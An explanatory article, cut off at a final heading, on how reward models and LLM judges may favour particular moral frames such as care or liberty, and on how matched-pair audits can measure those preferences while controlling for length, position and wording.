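# Hidden moral-frame preferences in reward models and automated graders

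## What is a moral frame, and how do graders score an answer?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by scoring their answers. The model writes answers, a second model called a grader scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use such scores to compare finished models. A grader is either a reward model or an LLM judge. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers so that it can give any answer a single number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, in words or numbers.

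An answer's moral frame is the set of moral considerations it appeals to, along with the vocabulary that goes with them. Two answers can state the same facts and make the same recommendation but use different frames, for example if one appeals to compassion and the other to freedom. A grader that scores these two answers differently has a preference about moral language, even if nobody intended it, and training may pass that preference on to the models the grader scores.

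### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on a preference dataset, a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), the developer writes guidelines about aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and crowdworkers interpret them when they choose between answers. Each choice combines several judgements, so an annotator who liked an answer for its accuracy and one who liked it for its warmth record the same preference.

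The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset, started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. The reward model inherits whatever associations between words the base model already had.

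Training then has to make the numbers agree with the choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis of reward modelling. Every item has an unseen strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its reward *r*, then

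$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. With a gap of zero, the predicted split is even. With a gap of 0.5, the term $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607, and 1 divided by 1.607 is about 0.62, so the first answer should win about 62% of comparisons. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

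The training program adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as it can. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gave the first answer a 62% chance of being chosen and the annotator chose it, the penalty is 0.47. If the annotator chose the other answer, the penalty is 0.97 and the correction is larger.

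The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the score gap from annotators' choices. If annotators compare many pairs of equally good answers, one in terms of care and one in terms of liberty, and pick the care version 62 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is 0.5. The formula can't distinguish this preference from a difference in quality. Even if annotators have no such preference, a reward model can learn to reward compassionate language when the more thorough answers in a dataset happen to use it more often.

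The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, limits how far the policy changes to raise its score, and so also affects how strongly a preference in the scores shows up in the policy's answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons themselves. Christian, Kirk and colleagues point out that this method captures equivalent preferences from the data, so skipping the reward model does not remove them.

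### Judges that work from instructions

An LLM judge doesn't need its own set of comparisons. Someone writes a prompt that contains the question, one or more answers, and instructions for scoring. In the simplest setup, the judge returns a single overall verdict. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that such verdicts match human preferences reasonably well. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time.

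Rubrics were first used for evaluation and are now also used in training. They are attractive for training because a program can't check advice the way it can check a sum or run code. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers questions in medicine and science, a language model reads a reference answer for each prompt and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items, with labels such as "Essential" or "Pitfall" to indicate their weight. The policy is then trained directly on the rubric score as its reward.

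*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that each came with about seven yes-or-no criteria chosen by experts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, and training and judging cost about $12 in all. The number of validation answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. To check whether the model had just adapted to its judge, the researchers generated new answers from the model before and after training and had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, score them. The second judge's scores also improved, but the researchers called this result inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed. It is still unclear how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from answers that suit Gemini.

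Generative reward models, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* also covers, fall between the two kinds of grader. They write a critique of an answer and then derive a score from it. Like judges, they work in words, but they learn from preference data, so their preferences could come from the same sources as a judge's or from that data.

A rubric can limit the effect of a grader's frame preference but not eliminate it. If the criterion is "states the cost of the work", two answers that give the same figure should both pass, even if their moral frames differ. If the criterion is "makes a convincing case", the grader has to apply its own standard of what is convincing, and the person who wrote the rubric may not know what that standard is.

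### Moral foundations, agency and communion

Researchers who test graders for frame preferences need names for the frames, and most borrow from moral psychology. The most popular scheme is moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues, which sorts moral concerns into five groups. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) briefly defines care as concern with preventing and relieving suffering, fairness as concern with equality and discrimination, loyalty as putting one's own group and its needs first, authority as respect for tradition and people of high rank, and sanctity as protecting what is pure or sacred. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found across four studies that liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three, while conservatives relied on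 all five more evenly.

That first list did not include liberty. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues argued for adding it in *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012), based on surveys of 11,994 self-described libertarians in the United States. These respondents valued individual liberty most and endorsed every other moral principle more weakly than liberals and conservatives did. They were not a representative sample, because they had chosen to visit a website about morality. Many researchers now count liberty as a sixth foundation.

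One of them, Kirgis, asked language models how wrong various acts are for *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). One act was a man telling his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a national sample of Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. These results show how models judge conduct, which may not predict how they would score two answers that give the same advice.

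A coarser scheme has two dimensions: agency, which covers individual achievement and freedom, and communion, which covers relationships and belonging. Christian, Thompson and colleagues used both schemes in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They took words from lists that psychologists had validated ("success" and "skills" for agency, "love" and "friends" for communion, and longer lists for the five foundations) and found that reward models with different base models ranked the words differently. Each word was the whole answer to a question such as what the greatest thing ever is, so changing the moral word also changed the entire content of the answer.

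Moral foundations theory has serious critics, some of whom object to its list of foundations. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* notes that the theory's own proponents accept that the original five foundations were arbitrary and incomplete. Others object to how the foundations are measured, a criticism the theory's founders have partly accepted. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues acknowledged evidence that scores on the original questionnaire do not compare meaningfully across countries. They built a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning reward according to contribution.

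A more radical objection is that morality has no separate foundations. Schein and Gray, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), argue that people understand all wrongs through a single template in which an agent harms a vulnerable victim. Womick, Kubin and colleagues tested this idea in twelve studies in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026). People's assumptions about who is vulnerable explained the link between their politics and their moral judgements, usually better than the foundations did. Defenders of the foundations replied to Gray in a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, arguing that harm is a large part of Western morality but not all of it.

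Research on graders doesn't need to settle most of this debate, because a label such as "loyalty" only has to pick out a recognisable way of writing, whether or not the mind has a separate faculty for it. Two of the criticisms still apply. A "fairness frame" is ambiguous until its author decides whether fairness means equality or proportionality. And if Womick and colleagues are right, an apparent change of foundation may actually be a change in who is harmed. Text about care tends to mention children and the sick, while text about loyalty tends to mention neighbours and compatriots, so a grader might be responding to the people mentioned rather than the moral principle.

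### Moral reframing in human readers

The idea that moral wording can influence a reader comes from research on people. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the moral concerns of people who would normally oppose it. Feinberg and Willer review about a decade of experiments on it, many of them successful. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help to overcome poverty and discrimination than after reading about patriotism and American dominance. Conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading about how dirty and impure pollution is than after reading about harm.

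The policy stays the same in these experiments, but the rest of the content often changes. One text makes the factual claim that the army reduces inequality, and the patriotic text does not. In another study from the review, one text accused Donald Trump of discriminating against minorities and the other accused him of dodging the Vietnam draft. The experiments show that the choice of moral argument matters to some readers, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of moral language alone.

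Later results are weaker, at least for climate change, the most heavily studied topic. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues including Feinberg, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little between the parties, although theories of targeted messages predict that they should vary. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to repeat a study that had put environmental appeals in patriotic terms. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025), a Turkish study with 699 participants, partly replicated an earlier experiment by Feinberg and Willer.

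Part of the trouble may be that experimenters misjudge their readers' values. In the three experiments of *Red, blue, and morally alike* (2026), Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues asked people for their top moral value instead of inferring it from their politics. Most liberals and most conservatives named care. Messages that matched a person's own top value helped modestly, and messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) found no benefit from matching among 715 American adults, though readers rated mismatched messages as less effective.

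That last measure is the closest to what an annotator does, since an annotator rates a text without having to change their opinion. Going by these studies, annotators' frame preferences in a preference dataset are probably small and depend on who the annotators are. Small preferences can still matter if training repeats them over many thousands of comparisons.

### One piece of advice in four frames

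A fictitious town still has lead water pipes. A resident asks a chatbot what the town should do about them, and the answer begins:

> The town should replace all 1,800 of its lead water pipes over the next five years. The work will cost about $9 million. Lead from the pipes gets into drinking water and can damage young children's brains.

Four versions of the answer share this opening word for word and differ only in the sentence that follows.

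| Moral frame | Last sentence |
|---|---|
| Care | Doing so would spare families needless suffering and protect the people who are least able to protect themselves. |
| Loyalty | Doing so would show that this town stands by its own and that neighbours never desert one another. |
| Authority | Doing so would fulfil the duty of public office and uphold the good order our elders left us. |
| Liberty | Doing so would leave people free to drink from their own taps without a hazard that others imposed. |

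A frame effect is the difference in score between any two of these answers. If a reward model gives the care version 2.1 and the liberty version 1.6, the frame effect is 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a prediction that the care version would win about 62% of comparisons between the two.

Each ending has eighteen words and starts with the same three, but the endings are not perfectly matched. The liberty sentence implies that somebody imposed the pipes on the residents, while the care sentence does not. The shared opening also includes a fact about children, which fits care better than authority. Most of the work in auditing a grader is keeping such mismatches small.

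Studies of graders often vary something else along with the moral frame, or instead of it. Position, the side an answer takes, is the easiest to confuse with the frame. An answer in favor of leaving the pipes in the ground and handing out water filters would take a different position from all four versions above. A grader might mark it down for a factual reason, such as that people forget to change filters, and we would learn nothing about moral language from that result.

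A moral frame is broader than moral vocabulary. A program that counts words from a list will find "duty", "free" and "authority" in a paragraph about the import duty on copper, free installation and the regional water authority, even though that paragraph makes no moral appeal. The program can also miss an appeal to loyalty such as "Nobody on Mill Street should be drinking this while the rest of us stand and watch", which contains hardly any listed words.

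Tone is also separate from moral frame. "It is a disgrace that these pipes are still in the ground" and "These pipes are due for replacement" could each introduce any of the four endings. In practice, though, the language of care tends to be warm and the language of authority formal, so a grader that favors warmth will look like one that favors care.

The stated author is whoever the text claims to come from. An answer may open with "As a paediatric nurse" or "Speaking as a Republican councillor", and a grader may score the same advice differently because of that label. The stated author is easy to confuse with the authority frame, but they are separate. An answer can use the authority frame by appealing to respect for public office without claiming that the mayor wrote it, and it can claim that the mayor wrote it without making that appeal.

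### What makes a preference hidden

A frame preference is hidden when it is not part of the grader's instructions and does not show up in ordinary accuracy benchmarks, whether or not anyone concealed it. A reward model's instructions are its annotators' guidelines, and a judge's are its prompt and rubric. If the developer's guidelines instruct annotators to favour compassionate answers, the preference behind a higher score for the care version of the lead-pipe advice is not hidden.

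Benchmarks miss moral-frame preferences because they need pairs of answers with a clear winner. RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, consists of prompts with a better and a worse answer, and a model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Suppose the better answer would lead by 3 points, but the worse one uses a moral frame that adds 0.5 to its score. The lead shrinks to 2.5, the better answer still wins, and accuracy does not change. The same half point would decide the order of two equally good answers, and many answers to moral and political questions are about equally good.

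Elle points out in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) that reward models scoring above 95% on RewardBench can still have social biases, in the form of chance associations from preference data, that can't be seen from the accuracy figure. Christian and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models, nine of them in the benchmark's top twenty. The single words that scored highest differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer.

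## How can an audit separate the frame from the content?

A matched-pair audit can find a frame preference that accuracy benchmarks miss. It requires pairs of answers that are equally good and differ only in moral frame, like the four endings to the lead-pipe advice. The auditor has the grader score both answers in every pair and checks whether one frame gets the higher score more often than chance would explain.

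Sorting existing answers by moral frame and comparing their average scores can mix the effect of the frame with other differences between the answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos than the positive ones, the comparison measures typos along with sentiment, and collecting more texts doesn't help. Similarly, answers about care may be longer than answers about liberty, or more often about medicine. Content also varies when researchers score every word in a model's vocabulary as an answer, search preference datasets with sparse autoencoders (tools that split a model's internal activity into recognisable features), or pair left-wing with right-wing statements, as in the TwinViews dataset.

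### Writing and checking the pairs

An auditor can write the pairs by hand, changing one sentence and keeping most of the text identical. This gives close control, but it is slow, and one writer's habits can affect the whole set. Alternatively, the auditor can instruct a language model to rewrite ordinary answers in terms of a moral frame such as care and change nothing else. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But language models also correct spelling, smooth out sentences and add unrequested words.

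People then need to check the pairs. Readers who don't know the purpose of the study can list the facts and the recommendation in each version, and the auditor can drop any pair whose lists differ. The liberty ending to the lead-pipe advice might fail this check because it hints that somebody imposed the pipes. Other readers can identify the moral concern each version appeals to, to confirm that the frame changed, and rate how well each version reads.

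Text-similarity software can't replace these readers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used such software to match criteria for judging moral arguments. They warn that a pair of criteria can score above their similarity threshold and still differ in detail, or score below it and express the same concern.

Even a well-matched pair contains different words, and language models react to almost any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, which on its own would suggest gender bias, but paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer in 14.1% of cases.

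Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this control to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. With the same method, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

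To measure how much wording alone changes scores, a frame audit can add a second care version of each answer in different words. If the two care versions differ in score as much as the care and liberty versions do, a single large gap between frames is weak evidence of a frame preference. But paraphrases should raise scores about as often as they lower them, while a frame preference shifts scores in the same direction each time. A preference smaller than the paraphrase noise in any one pair can therefore still show up over hundreds of pairs. Yang and colleagues test for direction separately, with a regression.

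### Scoring the pairs in both orders

A reward model scores each answer separately after the same prompt, so an auditor doesn't need to swap the order of the answers. The scores still contain a little noise, however. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and related systems on social and moral questions. When they rescored identical texts in batches of a different size, between 0.2% and 4.3% of preferences changed on a test of stereotypes. On a test where the two texts differed in little more than a pronoun, between 2% and 20% changed. An auditor should rescore some pairs to measure this noise before interpreting small gaps.

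The order in which an LLM judge reads two answers can decide its verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position biases but gave almost the same verdicts every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the bias.

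Position probably matters more when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had judges compare summaries of nearly equal length of the same news article. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges mostly favoured whichever summary was printed next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality. Matched frame pairs are designed to be equal in quality, so an auditor should expect many reversals.

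A judge's record on other material is also a poor guide. GPT-4o-mini was only 4.7 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in the small experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

To remove position bias from the average, the auditor should run every pair in both orders. If the judge picks the care version both times, care wins the pair. If the judge picks the same position both times, each version gets half a win. This scoring also shrinks the measured preference. If a judge goes by position in half of the pairs and picks the care version in 60% of the others, care's overall win rate is only 55%. The auditor should therefore also report the number of pairs in which the judge's choice changed with the order. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "equal"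 and having them assess the summaries criterion by criterion.

A judge can also score answers one at a time, which avoids the order problem but may produce a very different result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing answer from each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in 9% when they scored them separately. In another test, where the answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and direct comparisons in 2% to 7%. An auditor should therefore use the judge the same way the developer does.

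### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the win rate *p*, the share of pairs in which the care version beats the liberty version. Ghazaryan and Dönmez convert it into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A win rate of 50% gives zero, 62% gives about 0.5, and 38% gives about −0.5, so equal preferences in opposite directions are equally far from zero.

Neither number shows how large the gaps are. A reward model that adds 0.01 to every care answer has a win rate of 100%. Another might add 3 points to the care version in a quarter of the pairs and take away 0.1 in the rest. Its win rate is only 25%, although care is ahead by an average of 0.675 points. (These win rates count pairs that the reward model itself ranks, unlike the Bradley–Terry percentages, which are predictions about annotators.)

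To capture size, an auditor can use the standardised mean difference, also known as Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean care score} - \text{mean liberty score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If the average gap is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2, *d* is 0.25. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the gaps instead, which is usually much smaller when the two versions share most of their text. The same data then give a larger *d*, so auditors need to state which standard deviation they used.

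Raw score gaps can't be compared between reward models because developers use different training objectives, so each model has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how much the gender of a pronoun changed two reward models' scores for sentences about occupations. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 26.975 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B, mostly because Eurus gives much larger scores. Win rates can be compared between the two models. Eurus scored the female version higher in about 65% of pairs, and ArmoRM did so in about 51%.

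### A worked example

Suppose a grader prefers the care version in 230 of 400 pairs, a win rate of 57.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a proportion:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 53% to 62%. It excludes an even split, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In log-odds, the estimate is 0.30, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.50.

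This calculation assumes 400 independent pairs. If the auditor wrote four pairs for each of 100 questions, a grader that favours care on one pair about lead pipes will probably favour it on the other three. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters and finds that the standard error can be three times as large. For a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The same increase here would widen the interval to 48–67%, which includes an even split.

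For a reward model, the auditor should also calculate the gap within each pair before averaging, since

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Two versions of an answer that share most of their words will get similar scores, so the covariance is large and most of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If each set of 400 scores has a standard deviation of 2 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the average gap is 0.03 when the auditor analyzes the scores as pairs and 0.14 when the auditor treats the sets as independent. An average gap of 0.15 would be clear only in the paired analysis.

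Now suppose that a language model wrote the care versions and made half of them a dozen words longer than their liberty counterparts. The auditor splits the results:

| Pairs | Care wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Care version longer (200) | 126 | 63% |
| Equal length (200) | 104 | 52% |
| All (400) | 230 | 57.5% |

Among pairs of equal length, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so they don't clearly show a frame preference. If the frame adds two percentage points in every pair, length accounts for the other 5.5 of the 7.5 points above an even split. The two halves might also differ in subject, because a rewriter may add more words on some topics. A better check is to lengthen the short versions with neutral text and score them again.

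Auditors can't easily predict how much length will matter. In Zarei and colleagues' first set of summaries, the longer one won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, even though the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they forced all summaries to nearly the same length, that share fell to 57%. The correlation between extra length and winning was about 0.25 in the first set, but Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies, so the difference probably comes more from the texts and instructions than from the judges.

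An auditor who can't rewrite the texts can adjust for length statistically. Ghazaryan and Dönmez fitted a regression that predicts the preferred text from the difference in length, then used its prediction for texts of equal length. The adjustment changed their stereotype scores by at most 0.11, so length wasn't the main explanation for those scores.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a correction for the polish that a language model adds when it rewrites a text. They rewrite each answer once to change the attribute and again to change it back, then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so any polish it always adds appears in both and cancels out.

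For an answer *y* that starts in the liberty frame, write *C*(*y*) for its care rewrite, *L*(*C*(*y*)) for the version turned back into liberty, and *R* for the reward. The usual comparison and the corrected one are

$$\text{single rewrite: } R(C(y)) - R(y) \qquad \text{double rewrite: } R(C(y)) - R(L(C(y)))$$

For an answer that starts in the care frame, the corrected gap is *R*(*C*(*L*(*y*))) − *R*(*L*(*y*)). The estimated frame effect is the average of the corrected gaps over all the answers.

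Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One misspelt review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Judged by this single rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected review to begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

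Simple averages had suggested that widely used reward models strongly favour long answers, but the double-rewrite correction gave much smaller effects. Reber and colleagues concluded that much of the supposed length bias may come from how people had measured it. They did not study any moral frames.

Their proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption is a serious problem for moral frames. If the rewriter adds a dozen warm words whenever it writes about care and removes them whenever it writes about liberty, the extra words remain after the double rewrite and look like a frame effect. The method would fix the typos in the film reviews but not the length gap in the worked example. Some evidence suggests that direction matters. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality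 of ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one.

The other assumption is that side effects add the same amount to the reward in every frame. It fails if, for example, a reward model penalizes clumsy grammar more in an appeal to authority than in an appeal to care. An auditor can check for both problems by comparing the length and tone of the final care and liberty texts and asking readers to check the rewrites as they would any other pair.

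### When the test format produces the result

An odd prompt can undermine an audit even when the text pairs are good, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez provide the clearest warning of this. They turned existing datasets into pairs with a preferred and a rejected text, and closely studied five reward models that scored between 83 and 95 on RewardBench. The five did well at preferring safe answers (84% to 92% accuracy) and stories in which somebody follows a social norm (88% to 95%).

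The reward models' overall accuracy was between 70% and 75% on ETHICS, a dataset with five kinds of moral question. They scored 86% to 94% on deontology, which asks whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, and 93% to 98% on matching character traits to behaviour, but 42% to 56% on utilitarianism, where guessing gives 50%. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that reward models have learned to respect duties and ignore welfare.

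The low scores were due in large part to the prompts. Each utilitarian pair contains two situations, and the right choice is the more pleasant one. The original prompt asked "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and presented each situation as the answer, but neither description is a sensible answer to a yes-or-no question. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a description of a pleasant situation, all five models' scores rose to between 69% and 79%.

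The commonsense questions, which ask for the morally acceptable action, had a second fault. The researchers had paired neighbouring items in the dataset, but about half of those pairs joined unrelated stories from Reddit. They built new pairs from short items that were nearly identical apart from the morally important detail. The results for INF-ORM-70B, the model with the highest RewardBench score, show how much the format mattered:

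| Test of INF-ORM-70B | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.417 | 0.693 |
| Commonsense, neighbouring items | 0.481 | not reported |
| Commonsense, properly paired items | 0.394 | 0.996 |

Proper pairing alone made this model look worse, and it became almost perfect only with the new prompt. The long Reddit posts stayed hard under both prompts, so the format doesn't explain every low score.

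Zhu and Lazar found a similar problem in MoReBench, which scores models' moral reasoning against criteria written by philosophers. By their count, 44% of the criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rule requires. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores on the same answers by an average of 18.4 points.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of social bias show how an average can hide preferences. One test offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence to follow a short context. Overall, the reward model Skywork-8B showed almost no preference between the two, with log-odds of −0.037. But it chose the anti-stereotypical sentence in about 36% of pairs on gender, 42% on professions, 57% on race and 60% on religion, and these preferences nearly cancelled out. A grader that favours care in medical answers and liberty in answers about tax could look just as neutral on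 average, so an audit needs to report results by topic.

The two sentences in that test often make different factual claims, so the content isn't held constant. For example, a man "came here illegally" in one and is "a legal citizen" in the other. The pronoun test comes much closer to holding content constant, because its sentences are identical except for "he", "she" or "they". But using "they" required changing "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs, and several models scored those pairs differently from the rest.

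Which models appeared biased also depended on the test. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between pronouns but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the pronoun preferences. An auditor should therefore repeat a frame audit with several sensible prompts and be suspicious of any preference that appears under only one.

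Another control from the same study is an irrelevant text. With a prompt that gave no clear task, InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the text, the model strongly preferred the relevant sentence, and its overall preference against stereotypes became a mild preference for them.

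### Separating moral judgement from yes and no

LLM judges complicate the audit further because they give their verdicts in words. Huang (2026) studied this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using twenty moral dilemmas, each a choice between serving the greater good and following a moral rule. A model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should say "no" when asked whether it opposes it, but models often give the same answer to both questions. A model may favor a moral verdict, the word "yes" or "no" itself, or whichever option comes first in the prompt, and its answer to a single question doesn't show which.

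Huang varied them independently. Each model answered "approve" and "oppose" versions of every question, with "yes" printed first in some and "no" first in others. Let *d* be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good action when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the probability when "no" means endorsing it. A consistent model has a *d* of 0, and a model that always says "no" has a *d* of −1. The effects of word and position are then

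$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had a *d* of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. On a single yes-or-no question, it would have seemed to reject almost any action. Its underlying judgments, as measured by rating scales with varied wording, were close to those of the other models.

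A further test replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter meant which. This exposed a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expressed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked consistent on the simpler test, with a *d* of −0.08, but its preference for affirmative verdicts was +0.42. That result is fragile. Huang had created the opposite question by changing only one verb, and when he rewrote the whole question, the effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

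Huang's models judged dilemmas and did not grade answers, but two parts of his study matter for a frame audit. First, the distortions were largest where a model did not strongly favor either side and disappeared where it did. Matched pairs deliberately give a judge little reason to favor either answer. Second, although Huang collected 1.35 million responses, he treated the sample as at most 18 dilemmas when calculating uncertainty, because repeated questions about one dilemma don't show how a model handles others. For the same reason, an auditor who runs 400 pairs on 20 topics has a sample of at most 20.

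An auditor can use the same design by asking the judge which answer is better and, separately, which is worse, and by swapping the order and the labels. That makes eight versions of each comparison, or 3,200 judgements for 400 pairs. Huang also tried letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model record them. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, and the results closely matched those from the rating scales. A judge could similarly compare two answers in its own words and another model could classify the comparison, provided that the auditor checks some of the classifications by hand.

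## Do reward models favour one political side?

By 2024, several studies had found that chatbots lean left, and some evidence suggested that the lean appears during fine-tuning, not before it. Fine-tuning data usually reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness all at once, so it was hard to tell which of these aims, if any, was responsible. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested public reward models and then trained their own only on true and false statements. Almost all of the models gave left-wing statements higher scores on average. But the left-wing and right-wing statements took opposite positions, so the scores don't show whether the models favour the left's policies or its moral language.

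### Scoring paired political statements

Fulay and colleagues published TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. They generated the pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they instructed to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents", and the right-leaning one is that the matter should be left to employers.

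Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement on the wrong side. They also had Gemma-2B, a small Google model, classify every statement as liberal or conservative. It gave left statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave right statements an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative, so the right half of the dataset is less distinctive, at least to Gemma. Some right statements made a conservative argument in the left's usual style, such as one defending parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values.

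The three public reward models were a small one from the OpenAssistant project, a 3-billion-parameter one from the RAFT project, and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the standardised gap was larger in larger models. This is weak evidence that size affects the gap, because the models also differed in training data and method, and the gaps of three models would increase with size by chance one time in six.

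### Reward models trained only on facts

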